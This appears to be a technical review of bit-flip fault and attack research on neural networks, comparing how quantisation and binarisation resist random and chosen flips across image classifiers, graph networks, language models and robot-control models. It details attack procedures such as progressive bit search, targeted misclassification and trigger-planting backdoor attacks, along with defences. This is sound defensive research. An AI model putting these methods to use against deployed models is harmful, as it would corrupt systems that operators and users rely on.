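Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three language models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, using the standard 16-bit format. When the flip hit a stored weight as the model began to read the prompt, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, which asks for working computer programs. Huang and colleagues explain that a damaged weight disturbs every step of a long answer,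 while a multiple-choice answer depends on the first word produced. Tests on multiple-choice questions may overstate how well a code-writing model withstands bit flips.

Binary versions of BERT, an older language model that classifies text rather than writing it, are at the other extreme. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports their accuracy, averaged over five runs, with up to 10% of the weight bits flipped. With 4-bit signals, one version began to lose accuracy only when more than 5% of the bits were flipped, and its accuracy fell to 66% at 10%. With 8-bit signals, the decline began above 2%, and accuracy at 10% was no better than guessing between two answers. A second binary model lost 12 percentage points at 10% errors with 8-bit signals, but only 3.7 with 1-bit signals. In these models too, tolerance to errors depends on limiting the signals as well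 as the weights.

The gap between one error in a billion and one in fifty is large enough to count as evidence for the tolerance claim. But the models also differ in size, training and task, so not all of the gap can be attributed to binarisation. None of these experiments measures how accuracy changes with error rate in a language model with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, the formats for which the claim matters most in practice.

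### Averages and the worst few bits

An average over random flips can hide the flips an attacker would look for. The loss of 1.4 percentage points on ARC could mean either that every flip does slight harm or that about one flip in 37 reduces the model to guessing and the rest do nothing. The spread between runs suggests that a few flips do most of the harm. In one test in *RangeGuard*, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in 10 of 100 runs at the same low error rate.

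More runs don't solve the problem if the fatal bits are rare enough. Suppose that 10 of the 44 million bits in the CIFAR-10 network were each fatal alone. If each random pattern flipped 0.05% of the bits, 50 patterns would have a 78% chance of missing all ten. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an 8-bit offset, only about five random flips in a million would land on the scale factor or the offset. Random flips are also very unlikely to hit a set of bits that do harm only in combination.

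Stutz and colleagues tested both random and chosen bit flips, and found that chosen flips did far more damage. With their best 8-bit scheme and no clipping, about 22,000 random flips left accuracy at 94.9%, while 160 chosen flips reduced a network of the same kind to 8.8%, below chance. With strong clipping, about 440,000 random flips left accuracy at 92.8%, while 320 chosen flips left it at 39.2%. For chosen flips, they report the lowest accuracy from 80 attempts with varied settings, which is the right measure for an attacker who can try again.

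Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on errors chosen by an attack, although He and colleagues had concluded that such training was not a promising defence. Stutz and colleagues argue that the older bit search was unsuitable for training because it took one to two seconds per step and the number of bits it flipped depended on the number of steps. Their own attack follows the gradient, flips at most one bit per weight, and takes about 0.2 seconds per step, however many bits it flips.

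Training on chosen errors clearly helped on MNIST. After 240 chosen flips, a network trained on random errors scored 18.8% and one trained on chosen errors scored 58.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the two methods were close. Training on chosen errors scored higher at 320 flips (73.8% against 66.1%) but slightly lower at 160 and 480, and at 640 both networks scored below 23%. He and colleagues were wrong to dismiss the method altogether, but on CIFAR-10, the harder task, it added little to clipping and training on random errors.

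The comparison also shows that the number of flips needed depends heavily on the attack. The older search needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the CIFAR-10 network trained on random errors below 10% accuracy. The newer attack brought such a network down to 19.6% with 640 flips.

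## Attacks that ruin image classifiers, and how far binarisation raises their cost

Hong and colleagues flipped the bits of an 8-bit digit recogniser one at a time, and no single flip did serious damage. In the same year, Rakin and colleagues deliberately targeted quantised networks, looking for a short series of flips that would do serious damage. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to ruin a floating-point ResNet-18, but an attacker had to search for the right bits in the 8-bit version.

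### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues called their method progressive bit search. It is a white-box attack that also uses a small batch of images. The attacker does not need the correct labels, because the aim is to push the network away from the answers it gave before the attack. Each round adds one flip:

1. The program computes a gradient for every stored weight bit. In each layer it picks the bit with the largest gradient, provided that flipping it would increase the error.
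2. It flips the bit it picked in one layer, measures the error on the batch and flips the bit back. It does this for every layer in turn.
3. It keeps the flip that increased the error most, and the next round starts from the damaged network.

The trial flips are needed because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a bit flip can be a large one.

The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight times the bit's place value, so the search favours the top bits. The attack's public code, *BFA* by the GitHub user elliothe, includes a log of a run on ResNet-18. The first flip changed a stored weight in the first layer from 21 to −107 and lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 67.5%. The second changed another stored weight from −1 to 127 and lowered accuracy to 59.8%. Each flip moved its weight by 128 steps, the most that a single flip can in this format.

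On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues needed a median of 13 bit flips over five runs to push ResNet-18's accuracy below 0.2%. AlexNet, which has 489 million bits, took 17. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are larger than ResNet-18 but took only 11 each. The attack still worked with a batch of just 16 images.

They also varied the number of bits per weight in four networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the median number of flips needed to push accuracy below 11%.

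| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

Forty-nine of the 60 runs needed 20 flips or fewer. Rakin and colleagues saw no obvious relation between bit width and the number of flips. This agrees with the calculation that flipping the top bit of a 4-bit code moves a weight about as far as flipping the top bit of an 8-bit code.

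These results refuted the claim that quantisation alone prevents bit-flip attacks from ruining a network. Quantisation limits each flip to a change of 128 steps, but a dozen flips of that size, placed together, are enough to ruin a network. Some 8-bit networks fail after a single chosen flip. In another log in elliothe's code, changing one quantised weight from −41 to 87 near the start of MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

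Flips near the start of a network usually do the most harm because every later layer works with the damaged signals. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues reduced accuracy to 10.1% with 20 flips in the first layer, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. The sign-flip study by Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025, also circulated as *No Data, No Optimization*) found the same pattern in a full-precision ShuffleNet. One flip chosen from the first ten layers removed 93.9% of its accuracy, and one chosen from the last ten removed 0.01%. This matters for binarisation because designers of binary networks often leave the first layer at higher precision.

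### Training with binary weights

A finished network can't simply be reduced to the signs of its weights, because its accuracy would collapse. In binarisation-aware training, the defence that He and colleagues proposed in 2020, the network learns with binary weights from the start. The training program keeps a hidden full-precision copy of each weight w. Whenever the network processes an image, the program replaces w with

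m × sign(w), where m is the average of |w| over the layer.

For example, a layer with the weights 0.30, −0.02, 0.05 and −0.11 has m = 0.12, so the network computes with 0.12, −0.12, 0.12 and −0.12.

Training then has to adjust the hidden weights, but the sign function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it provides no useful gradient. The usual remedy is to compute the gradient for the binary weight and apply it to the hidden weight as if the sign function were not there. When repeated updates move a hidden weight past zero, its binary version changes sign. After training, the operator stores only the signs and one magnitude per layer.

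Piece-wise clustering is the milder version. The weights keep several bits each, but training adds a penalty to the usual error:

λ × (‖W⁺ − mean(W⁺)‖ + ‖W⁻ − mean(W⁻)‖), summed over the layers.

W⁺ stands for a layer's positive weights and W⁻ for its negative ones. The double bars measure how far the weights in each group lie from the group's average. In the four-weight example, the penalty pulls 0.30 and 0.05 towards 0.175, and −0.02 and −0.11 towards −0.065. λ sets the strength of the pull, and elliothe's training script uses 0.001.

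After clustering, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit code still changes the weight by 128 steps, but each step is smaller because clustering shrinks the largest weights, which set the scale factor. Clustering also leaves few weights near zero, which a top-bit flip would make much larger. In the ResNet-18 log, such a flip turned −1 into 127, whereas flipping the top bit of 100 gives −28, a smaller weight of the opposite sign.

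He et al. reported that the attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% on a defended ResNet-20 as on an undefended one. For VGG-11, an older and simpler design, the defence increased the number of flips needed by a factor of 480.1.

Both methods require training. Rakin and colleagues had converted ImageNet models to 8 bits without retraining, losing about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024), a paper on defending networks that compute with light, lists binarisation-aware training among defences that usually require a huge amount of retraining computation. The amount is modest for a small image classifier but grows with the size of the model.

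### Binary signals and wider layers

RA-BNN, a 2021 defence from several of the same researchers, binarised the signals between layers as well as the weights. Its comparison using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the two steps.

| Version of ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | Flips needed | Compared with 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7% | 28 | 1 |
| Binary weights | 89.0% | 89 | 3.2 |
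| Binary weights and signals | 82.3% | 1,080 | 38.6 |

Binarising the weights alone roughly tripled the number of flips an attack needed. This is close to the fivefold increase calculated earlier for one example layer, and much smaller than the increases that He and colleagues reported. Most of the gain came from binarising the signals as well, but this made the network less accurate. The fully binary network misclassified 17.7% of images before any attack, compared with 7.3% for the 8-bit one.

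A rough calculation shows why binary signals help. Suppose a neuron receives n signals, each +1 or −1, through n weights of magnitude m. Flipping one weight moves the neuron's sum by exactly 2m. If the neuron passes on only the sign of the sum, the flip changes its output only if the sum was already close to the threshold. If the terms in the sum behave like coin tosses, the chance of this is about 0.8/√n. That is about one in 15 in the early layers of ResNet-20, where n is 144, and about one in 30 in its last layers, where n is 576. When the output changes, it can only switch between +1 and −1, so the neuron can't pass a huge number to the next layer. With 8-bit signals, a shift in the sum usually changes what the next layer receives.

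However, part of the gain may come from a weaker search. Progressive bit search ranks bits by gradient, and binary signals pass through a sign function at every layer, so the attacker has to use an approximate gradient. Rakin and colleagues argued in 2019 that their search avoided this problem because it computed gradients directly for the quantised weights, but that argument doesn't cover binary signals. The trial flips correct some of the error, though only for candidates the gradient has already picked. A search that doesn't rely on gradients might therefore need far fewer than 1,080 flips.

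RA-BNN widens the network to recover the lost accuracy. Each layer of an image network consists of parallel channels, and each channel detects one feature. RA-BNN gives every layer extra channels, each with an on/off switch, and training sets these switches along with the weights, so only the layers that benefit from more channels grow. An on/off choice has no useful gradient either, so during training the method uses a smooth, partly random substitute called a Gumbel-Sigmoid function.

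A binary network can be about 2.8 times as wide as an 8-bit one and occupy the same number of bits. Each of its weights takes an eighth of the memory. Giving every layer k times as many channels multiplies the number of weights by about k², because each channel takes input from every channel in the previous layer. Each weight also matters less in a wider network. By the calculation above, doubling the number of channels reduces by about 30% the chance that a flip changes a neuron's output.

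The ImageNet results support both claims for widening. After 5,000 flips, the ordinary fully binary network's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 4.3%, while the widened one's fell from 60.9% to 37.1%, though 5,000 flips are a smaller share of the bits in a wider network. Widening did not fully restore the clean accuracy lost to binarisation. The 8-bit ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked starts at 69.5%, so replacing it with the widened binary network would lower accuracy by more than 8 percentage points even without an attack.

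### Why the multipliers disagree

The published figures for how much these defences raise the number of flips range from about 3 to 480.

| Reported by | Comparison | Increase in flips |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Defended and undefended ResNet-20 | 19.3 times |
| He and colleagues | Defended and undefended VGG-11 | 480.1 times |
| RA-BNN, on the 2020 defence | Binary weights | 4 to 28 times |
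| RA-BNN | Binary and 8-bit weights, ResNet-20 | 3.2 times |
| RA-BNN | Binary weights and signals and 8-bit weights, ResNet-20 | 38.6 times |
| RA-BNN | Widened binary networks on CIFAR-10 | 125 times (preprint), up to 100 times (published version) |

Some of the disagreement comes from the baseline. RA-BNN divides by the 28 flips that its own 8-bit ResNet-20 needed, but the 8-bit ResNet-20 of 2019 needed a median of 10. Dividing by 10 instead would raise the multiplier for binary weights from 3.2 to 8.9, and for the fully binary network from 38.6 to 108. Because the baseline is so small, the spread between the five runs on the 2019 network could alone change any multiplier by a factor of more than two.

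An increase of 19.3 times means about 190 flips from a baseline of 10 and about 540 from a baseline of 28, but RA-BNN's binary ResNet-20 needed only 89. The baseline therefore can't be the only difference, and the defended networks or the searches run against them must have differed as well. RA-BNN also summarises the 2020 results as increases of 4 to 28 times, which doesn't fit the 480.1 times for VGG-11. A reasonable estimate for binary weights alone is an increase of between 3 and 30 times, with 480 as an unexplained exception.

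The experiments also stop at different points. On CIFAR-10, flips are counted until accuracy falls close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, RA-BNN stopped after 5,000 flips, although neither binary network had fallen to the guessing level of 0.1%. Dividing 5,000 by the 13 flips that ruined the 8-bit ResNet-18 gives a multiplier of at least 385, but this compares a collapsed 8-bit network with a badly damaged binary one.

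RA-BNN's fully binary ResNet-20 failed after an attacker flipped 1,080 chosen bits, about one in 250 of its roughly 270,000 one-bit weights. The 8-bit version failed after 28 flips, about one bit in 77,000.

### Cheaper ways to raise the count

Networks with 8-bit weights can also force an attacker to flip a thousand bits. Stutz and colleagues trained an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with clipped weights and random errors, and progressive bit search needed about twice as many flips against it as against RA-BNN's fully binary ResNet-20. The comparison is loose because the 8-bit network had about 20 times as many weights, but it suggests that training can give much of binarisation's protection while keeping 8-bit weights. A stronger search, like the one Stutz and colleagues built, would probably need fewer flips against binary networks too.

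Another option is to protect the few weights that matter most. Error-correcting codes or spare copies of the bits could do this. Galil and colleagues used their own ranking to choose which weights to protect, then attacked each network with up to ten flips chosen by progressive bit search. The table gives the share of accuracy each network lost.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
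|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy. They also stopped at ten flips, and an attacker could keep flipping bits in the unprotected weights. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy or require retraining. It could also be combined with binarisation. In *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, a summary of the research project behind binarisation-aware training, Yao and Fan list combining such training with hardware protection as an open challenge.

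### A binary network that failed after five flips

Galil and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict RA-BNN. They binarised a ResNet-18 using RA-BNN's method and attacked it with sign flips. The table compares the share of accuracy it lost with the share a full-precision ResNet-18 lost under the same attack.

| Flips | Full precision | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.3% | 12.9% |
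| 3 | 27.1% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 70.6% | 96.5% |

From the third flip onwards, the binary network did worse than the undefended one. Galil and colleagues conclude that "binarization alone offers negligible protection". If their binary network had started at 60.9% accuracy, like RA-BNN's widened network, five flips would have left it with about 6%. RA-BNN's network still had 37.1% accuracy after 5,000 flips chosen by gradient search.

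They do not give the dataset, the clean accuracy or the layers they binarised, so their account of the experiment cannot settle the matter. The dataset was probably not CIFAR-10, because a network that lost 96.5% of its accuracy there would end up near 3%, and even a network that gives every image the same label scores 10%. ImageNet, which they used for most of their other experiments, is more likely.

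A better clue is that the attack selects weights by size. It takes the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one from each kernel, the small grid of weights that a channel slides across the image. All the weights in a binary layer are the same size, so the attack could not rank them and would in effect flip bits at random within the layer that has the largest magnitude. Five such flips could hardly do more harm than 5,000 chosen by gradient. Some software keeps the hidden full-precision weights from training, and ranking by those would break the tie, but each flip would still move a weight by only 2m.

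The most likely explanation is that the attack hit weights that were not binary. If the first layer stayed in floating point, as it did in the binary network that Hong and colleagues tested, it would contain weights of very different sizes, and the attack would pick the largest. Flips also tend to do the most damage in that layer. Progressive bit search, as Rakin and colleagues defined it, searches only the stored codes of quantised weights, so it would never flip bits in a layer left in floating point. The same network could therefore withstand thousands of flips from progressive bit search but fail after five from the other attack.

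The gradient search may also have worked poorly on binary signals and missed a few fatal bits that the sign-flip attack happened to find. This is less likely, because a single flip in a fully binary layer has very little effect on later signals.

If the first explanation is right, Galil and colleagues attacked a part of the network that had not been binarised, and their conclusion is too broad to cover the binary layers. It would still hold for a network deployed with that part unprotected, because an attacker can choose to target it. The 5,000-flip result would then measure the strength of the binary layers and overstate that of the whole network. Running both attacks on one network, with the precision of every layer listed, would settle the question.

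## Targeted attacks, and tasks other than image classification

The flip counts given so far for chosen-bit attacks come mostly from attacks that ruin an image classifier's overall accuracy. An attacker may instead want one particular error, or may target a network that does a different task. Binary weights still raise the number of flips needed to redirect a classifier's answers, but only to a few dozen, and they do not reliably protect against attacks that plant a hidden trigger.

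### Sending images to a chosen class

T-BFA, the targeted attack from 2020, runs progressive bit search with a different measure of error. Rakin and colleagues wrote three versions. The first makes the network classify images of every class as a single target class. The second does this only to images of one source class and ignores the effect on other classes. The third, the stealthy version, also targets one source class, but its error measure includes mistakes on the other classes, so the search avoids flips that cause them.

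They tried all three on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the defences that He and colleagues proposed. The table gives the average number of flips.

| Attack | 8-bit weights | Piece-wise clustering | Binary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class to one target | 5.2 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
| One class to another | 4.4 | 3.0 | 17 |
| One class to another, stealthy | 3.6 | 8.6 | 16 |

The attack moved more than 97% of the intended images to the target class in every case. Rakin and colleagues report that it needed about 2 times as many flips against piece-wise clustering and about 5 times as many against binary weights, but those figures fit only the stealthy version. Across all three versions, clustering multiplied the number of flips by 0.7 to 2.4, which is too little to rely on when the counts are this small. Binary weights multiplied it by 3.9 to 6.8.

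That increase falls within the range of 3 to 30 times estimated for attacks that ruin accuracy, so limiting weight values also makes targeted attacks take more effort. It does not prevent them, because 36 flips were enough for the hardest of these attacks. The stealthy version also did noticeable damage, leaving accuracy on the other classes at 66.3% in the 8-bit network and 73.0% in the binary one, compared with clean accuracies of 91.9% and 88.2%.

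Rakin and colleagues also varied the number of bits per weight in ResNet-20, using one pair of classes.

| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Every class to one target | One class to another | Stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.9% | 6.0 flips | 2.2 flips | 4.4 flips |
| 6 | 92.4% | 6.2 flips | 2.0 flips | 1.6 flips |
| 4 | 91.3% | 4.4 flips | 4.0 flips | 16.4 flips |
| 2 | 90.3% | 37.6 flips | 17.6 flips | 19.6 flips |

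Going from 8 bits to 4 gave no consistent protection. The stealthy attack needed more flips at 4 bits, but it left accuracy on the other classes at 12.8%, so it was no longer stealthy. Going to 2 bits raised the number of flips needed to about the level of binary weights. The paper's quantisation formula makes each 2-bit weight −1, 0 or +1 times the layer's largest weight, so the weights are ternary before any attack. Ternary weights may therefore protect about as well as binary ones and reduce accuracy slightly less, though the evidence comes from one small network. After the stealthy attack, accuracy on the other classes was 84.6% at 2 bits and 80.3% at 8 bits, so the attack needed more flips at 2 bits but would have been harder to notice.

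### Why redirecting images can take fewer flips than ruining accuracy

Sending every image to one class reduces a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10% accuracy, the same level at which an untargeted attack stops. T-BFA did this with about 4 flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20, compared with 28 for the untargeted search. With binary weights, T-BFA needed 35.5 flips, while RA-BNN reported 89 for the untargeted attack on its own binary ResNet-20. The untargeted counts therefore overstated how many flips an attacker needs, even if the attacker only wants to ruin the network's accuracy.

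This is mostly because of how the last layer works. On ResNet-20 and VGG-11, the stealthy attack flipped bits only in that layer, and the attack that sent every class to one target made more than 90% of its flips there. Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer, and its score is a weighted sum of the features detected by earlier layers. If these features come from ReLU, they are never negative, so raising one weight in the target's row raises the target's score for every image that contains the feature. A few such flips add up, and no later layer can weaken their effect. In a binary layer, each flip adds less to the score, so the attacker needs more flips.

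The way the search measures error probably matters too. In an untargeted attack, the error for an image keeps growing after the network misclassifies it, so the search can waste flips on images that are already wrong. In a targeted attack, the error for an image shrinks almost to zero once the network assigns it to the target class, so the search concentrates on images not yet in that class.

Targeted attacks sometimes need more bit flips than untargeted ones. On ImageNet, making the network classify every image as one target class took 32.6 flips on ResNet-18 and 21 on ResNet-34, while the untargeted attack needed medians of 13 and 11. With 1,000 classes, the target has to outscore 999 others on every image, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores highest.

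Rakin and colleagues tested whether securing the whole last layer would stop T-BFA. All three versions still succeeded, with fewer than 30 additional flips.

### Planted triggers and single images

A planted trigger is a small patch that, whenever it appears in an image, makes a damaged network give the attacker's chosen answer. Without the patch, the network works almost normally. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether binarisation prevents such attacks. They used two network designs on four image datasets and allowed the attacker at most 50 flips.

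One of the attacks, TBT, changes only the last layer. The attacker picks the features that matter most to the target class, designs a patch that strongly activates them, and flips bits in the weights that connect them to that class. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the patch that the network assigns to the target class.

| Dataset and network | No defence | Binary weights | Binary weights and signals |
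|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 70.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.1% | 90.4% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 95.8% | 99.8% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 65.9% | 58.4% | 47.4% |
| STL-10, ResNet-32 | 100.0% | 72.5% | 29.4% |
| STL-10, VGG16 | 64.1% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-32 | 100.0% | 63.3% | 31.4% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 69.7% | 72.3% | 40.2% |

Binary weights made the attack more successful in five of the eight cases. Binarising the signals as well, as RA-BNN does, made the attack more successful in three cases and much less successful in most of the others.

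Wang and colleagues also tested ProFlip, a trigger attack that can flip bits in any layer, and TA-LBF, which makes the network misclassify one chosen image without a patch. The next table shows the average of the eight success rates for each attack and adds Aegis, Wang and colleagues' own defence.

| Attack | No defence | Binary weights | Binary weights and signals | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
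| TBT | 79.7% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 17.4% |
| ProFlip | 88.4% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 22.1% |
| TA-LBF | 80.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 9.6% |

They conclude that binarisation makes networks even more vulnerable to targeted attacks. The evidence is strongest for attacks on a single image. These always succeeded against undefended ResNet-32 networks, and binary weights raised their success rate against VGG16 from 52–81% to at least 98%. The results for trigger attacks are mixed and support only the weaker conclusion that binarisation is not a dependable defence.

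T-BFA's results are compatible with this. If binary weights raise the number of flips needed from 5 to 36, an attacker who can make 50 flips succeeds against both networks. That explains why the defence might not help, but not why it sometimes does harm.

Wang and colleagues give no mechanism for this, but two features of the attacks may explain it. A trigger attack like TBT calculates new values for some weights, then flips every bit that differs. Changing an 8-bit weight can take several flips, some of which barely alter its value, while changing a binary weight always takes one. In the one attack for which Wang and colleagues list the flips, three out of ten changed low-order bits. This explanation would fit their introduction, which reports that TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary network but only 50 on its binary version. Their tables can't confirm those numbers, because the attacks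 in them were limited to 50 flips.

The other feature is that the attacker designs the input. Binary weights limit how far a flip moves a weight, but the flip's effect also depends on the incoming signal, which the attacker can make large through the design of the patch. The attacker can't do this if the signals are binary too, which may be why RA-BNN's method did better against TBT than binary weights alone.

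### Defences that do not depend on precision

Aegis leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers, so that the network can output a prediction at any of several depths. For each request it picks a few exits at random and uses the first one that is confident enough. An attack that changes only the last layer will often have no effect, because most predictions come from earlier exits. Wang and colleagues also train the exits on hidden-layer outputs from a copy of the network with flipped bits, so that they learn to classify inputs despite the flips.

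In their tests, Aegis lowered clean accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.0 percentage points, while binary weights lowered it by between 1.3 and 11.2. Adaptive attacks that target all the exits at once succeeded between 10% and 61% of the time with 50 flips, depending on the attack and the network. Aegis is therefore a much better defence than binarisation against these attacks, but an attacker who adapts to it still has a fair chance of succeeding.

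*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) instead hides where the weights are in memory. Each time the model loads, the software inserts a random number of dummy neurons and layers, which shift the real weights without changing the output. An attacker who used the original model to choose which bits to flip then hits other bits, causing nearly random errors. On five networks, T-BFA's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 0.1% and 21.4%. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of its original value.

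The attacker in these tests knows how the defence works but cannot read the altered model. Yan and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that flips all the bits near each original position, and in all but one case it succeeded on less than 9% of images. This is a weak test, because a dummy layer can move the weights much further than the range the attack covers. An attacker who can read the loaded model could find the new positions. In their comparison with binary networks, Yan and colleagues report exactly the same success rates as *Aegis*, so the comparison is not independent confirmation that binarisation fails.

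### Graph networks

Graph networks process objects connected by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. Each layer adds up the signals from an object's neighbours and passes the sum through a small ordinary network. To classify molecules, a graph network must produce different outputs for different structures.

In *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Kummer (2023) found that the standard attack on image classifiers had limited effect on quantised graph networks. An attack designed to stop these networks from distinguishing graph structures made their output random by flipping a small fraction of their bits. This attack looks for two inputs that produce very different outputs, then flips bits that make those outputs alike.

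A bit flip can do this kind of damage without making a weight large. Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, show that one flip can be enough in special cases. Suppose two inputs x and y differ in a single element i, and only one neuron distinguishes them. The difference between that neuron's two sums is wᵢ × (xᵢ − yᵢ), which disappears if a flip turns wᵢ into zero. One flip can do this when the 8-bit code for wᵢ contains only one 1, as the codes for 4 and 16 do. Limiting the size of weights does not prevent this failure. Binary weights would, because they can never be zero, but ternary weights would not.

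According to the theory, the number of bits per value is one of the factors that affect how vulnerable a graph network is. *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) tests a repair method at a fixed precision of 8 bits, so its experiments don't measure any protection from limiting values. The method sets the smallest weights to zero before deployment. Attackers tend to flip the top bits of weights near zero, so this draws them towards weights that the software can restore exactly by resetting them to zero. Piece-wise clustering, by contrast, moves weights away from zero.

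Crossfire also stores checksums that locate changed weights and keeps safe copies of some weights as decoys. In 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, it had a 21.8% higher probability of restoring the network exactly than competing methods.

### Robot control

Experiments on robot-control models compare precisions directly. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) attacked several such models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They allowed flips in the weights but not in the scale factors, and measured how often the robot completed its task in simulation.

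The models differ in their output stage. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 preset values, as a language model chooses words. Its variant OpenVLA-OFT computes the movement directly as a number. The π₀ and π₀.₅ models use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. The table gives the number of chosen bit flips that reduced the success rate to zero.

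| Model | Weight precision | Success before attack | Flips to reach 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8-bit | 88.9% | 3 |
| OpenVLA | 4-bit | 76.7% | 2 |
| π₀ | 8-bit | 56.7% | about 100 |
| π₀ | 4-bit, one scale factor per small group | about as at 8 bits | about 100 |
| π₀.₅ | 8-bit | 93.3% | 300 |

As in image classifiers, going from 8 bits to 4 gave no protection. Gao and colleagues did not test binary weights. Their comparison with floating point does support the claim that quantised networks tolerate random flips better. In a bfloat16 version of OpenVLA-OFT, ten or more random flips produced NaNs. At 8 bits, 300 random flips changed its movements by only about 0.5% of their normal size.

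The number of flips needed differs much more between output stages than between 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, π₀ withstood about 30 times as many flips as OpenVLA, and OpenVLA-OFT failed after a single flip. That is a bigger difference than binary weights made against T-BFA. But the models also differ in size and training, so the output stage may not be the only cause. Part of the gap may also reflect how well the search works, since an earlier version of the attack needed about 1,000 flips on π₀, and changing what the search optimised cut this to about 100.

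A robot also has more opportunities to fail than an image classifier. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up over about 200 steps. On the longest set of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 50% to zero after one flip. Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm by changing its model's weights in software to imitate 100 chosen flips. The arm then succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 before the change and 16 of 20 with 100 random flips. The random flips were spread over all eight bit positions, while 96 of the chosen ones were top bits, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the choice of weights and how much from the choice of bits.

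Protecting a few weights worked on OpenVLA but not on π₀. When one early layer, which held 3.1% of the weights, was secured, OpenVLA still completed 60% of its tasks after 100 flips chosen from the remaining weights. Securing 14% of the part of π₀ that generates movements did not stop the attack, because the attack's search found harmful bits elsewhere.

Targeted attacks on OpenVLA had mixed results. On recorded scenes, three flips reversed the command to open or close the gripper in 99% of steps and barely changed the arm's movement. Gao and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger that would leave the robot working normally until a checkerboard pattern appeared. This failed because the 10 to 30 flips reduced the robot's success to zero even without the pattern.

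## The parameters that quantisation leaves at high precision

Most of the experiments described so far allowed flips only in quantised weights. But a deployed model usually stores its biases, normalisation weights and scale factors in the same memory, and one flip in these parameters can do far more harm than one flip in an 8-bit weight.

### Why these parameters stay at high precision

An 8-bit layer multiplies weight codes by signal codes and adds up the products. Each product can be as large as 16,384, so the hardware keeps the running total in a 32-bit integer called the accumulator. One unit in the accumulator represents the weights' scale factor times the signals' scale factor. Abumandour and colleagues explain that integer-only software stores each bias as a 32-bit integer in the same units, so the hardware can add it to the total without converting it. Rounding biases to 8 bits would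 save very little memory, because a layer has only one per output channel, and the rounding error would shift every output of that channel by the same amount. The machine-learning library PyTorch keeps the biases of quantised layers in floating point.

Many language models have few biases or none, but they have normalisation weights. At several points the model divides its signals by their typical size, then multiplies each channel by its own normalisation weight. The official model files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store these weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Scale factors are normally floating-point numbers too, because they have to match whatever size the weights in a group have.

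### How far one flip can reach

Flipping bit k of an integer bias changes its value by s × 2ᵏ, where s is the value of one accumulator step. The same rule applies to weight codes, but k can be as high as 31 for a bias and only 7 for an 8-bit weight.

In the earlier example layer, the largest weight is 0.5. If the largest input is 2, s is (0.5/127) × (2/127), or about 0.000062. The worst flip in a weight changes its code by 128. When the input has its largest code, 127, this flip moves the sum by 128 × 127 = 16,256 steps, or about 1.0. Flipping bit 14 of the bias moves the sum by 16,384 steps, so flipping any bit from 14 to 31 moves it further than the worst flip in any one weight, whatever the two scale factors are. Flipping the top bit moves the sum by 2^31 steps, or about 133,000.

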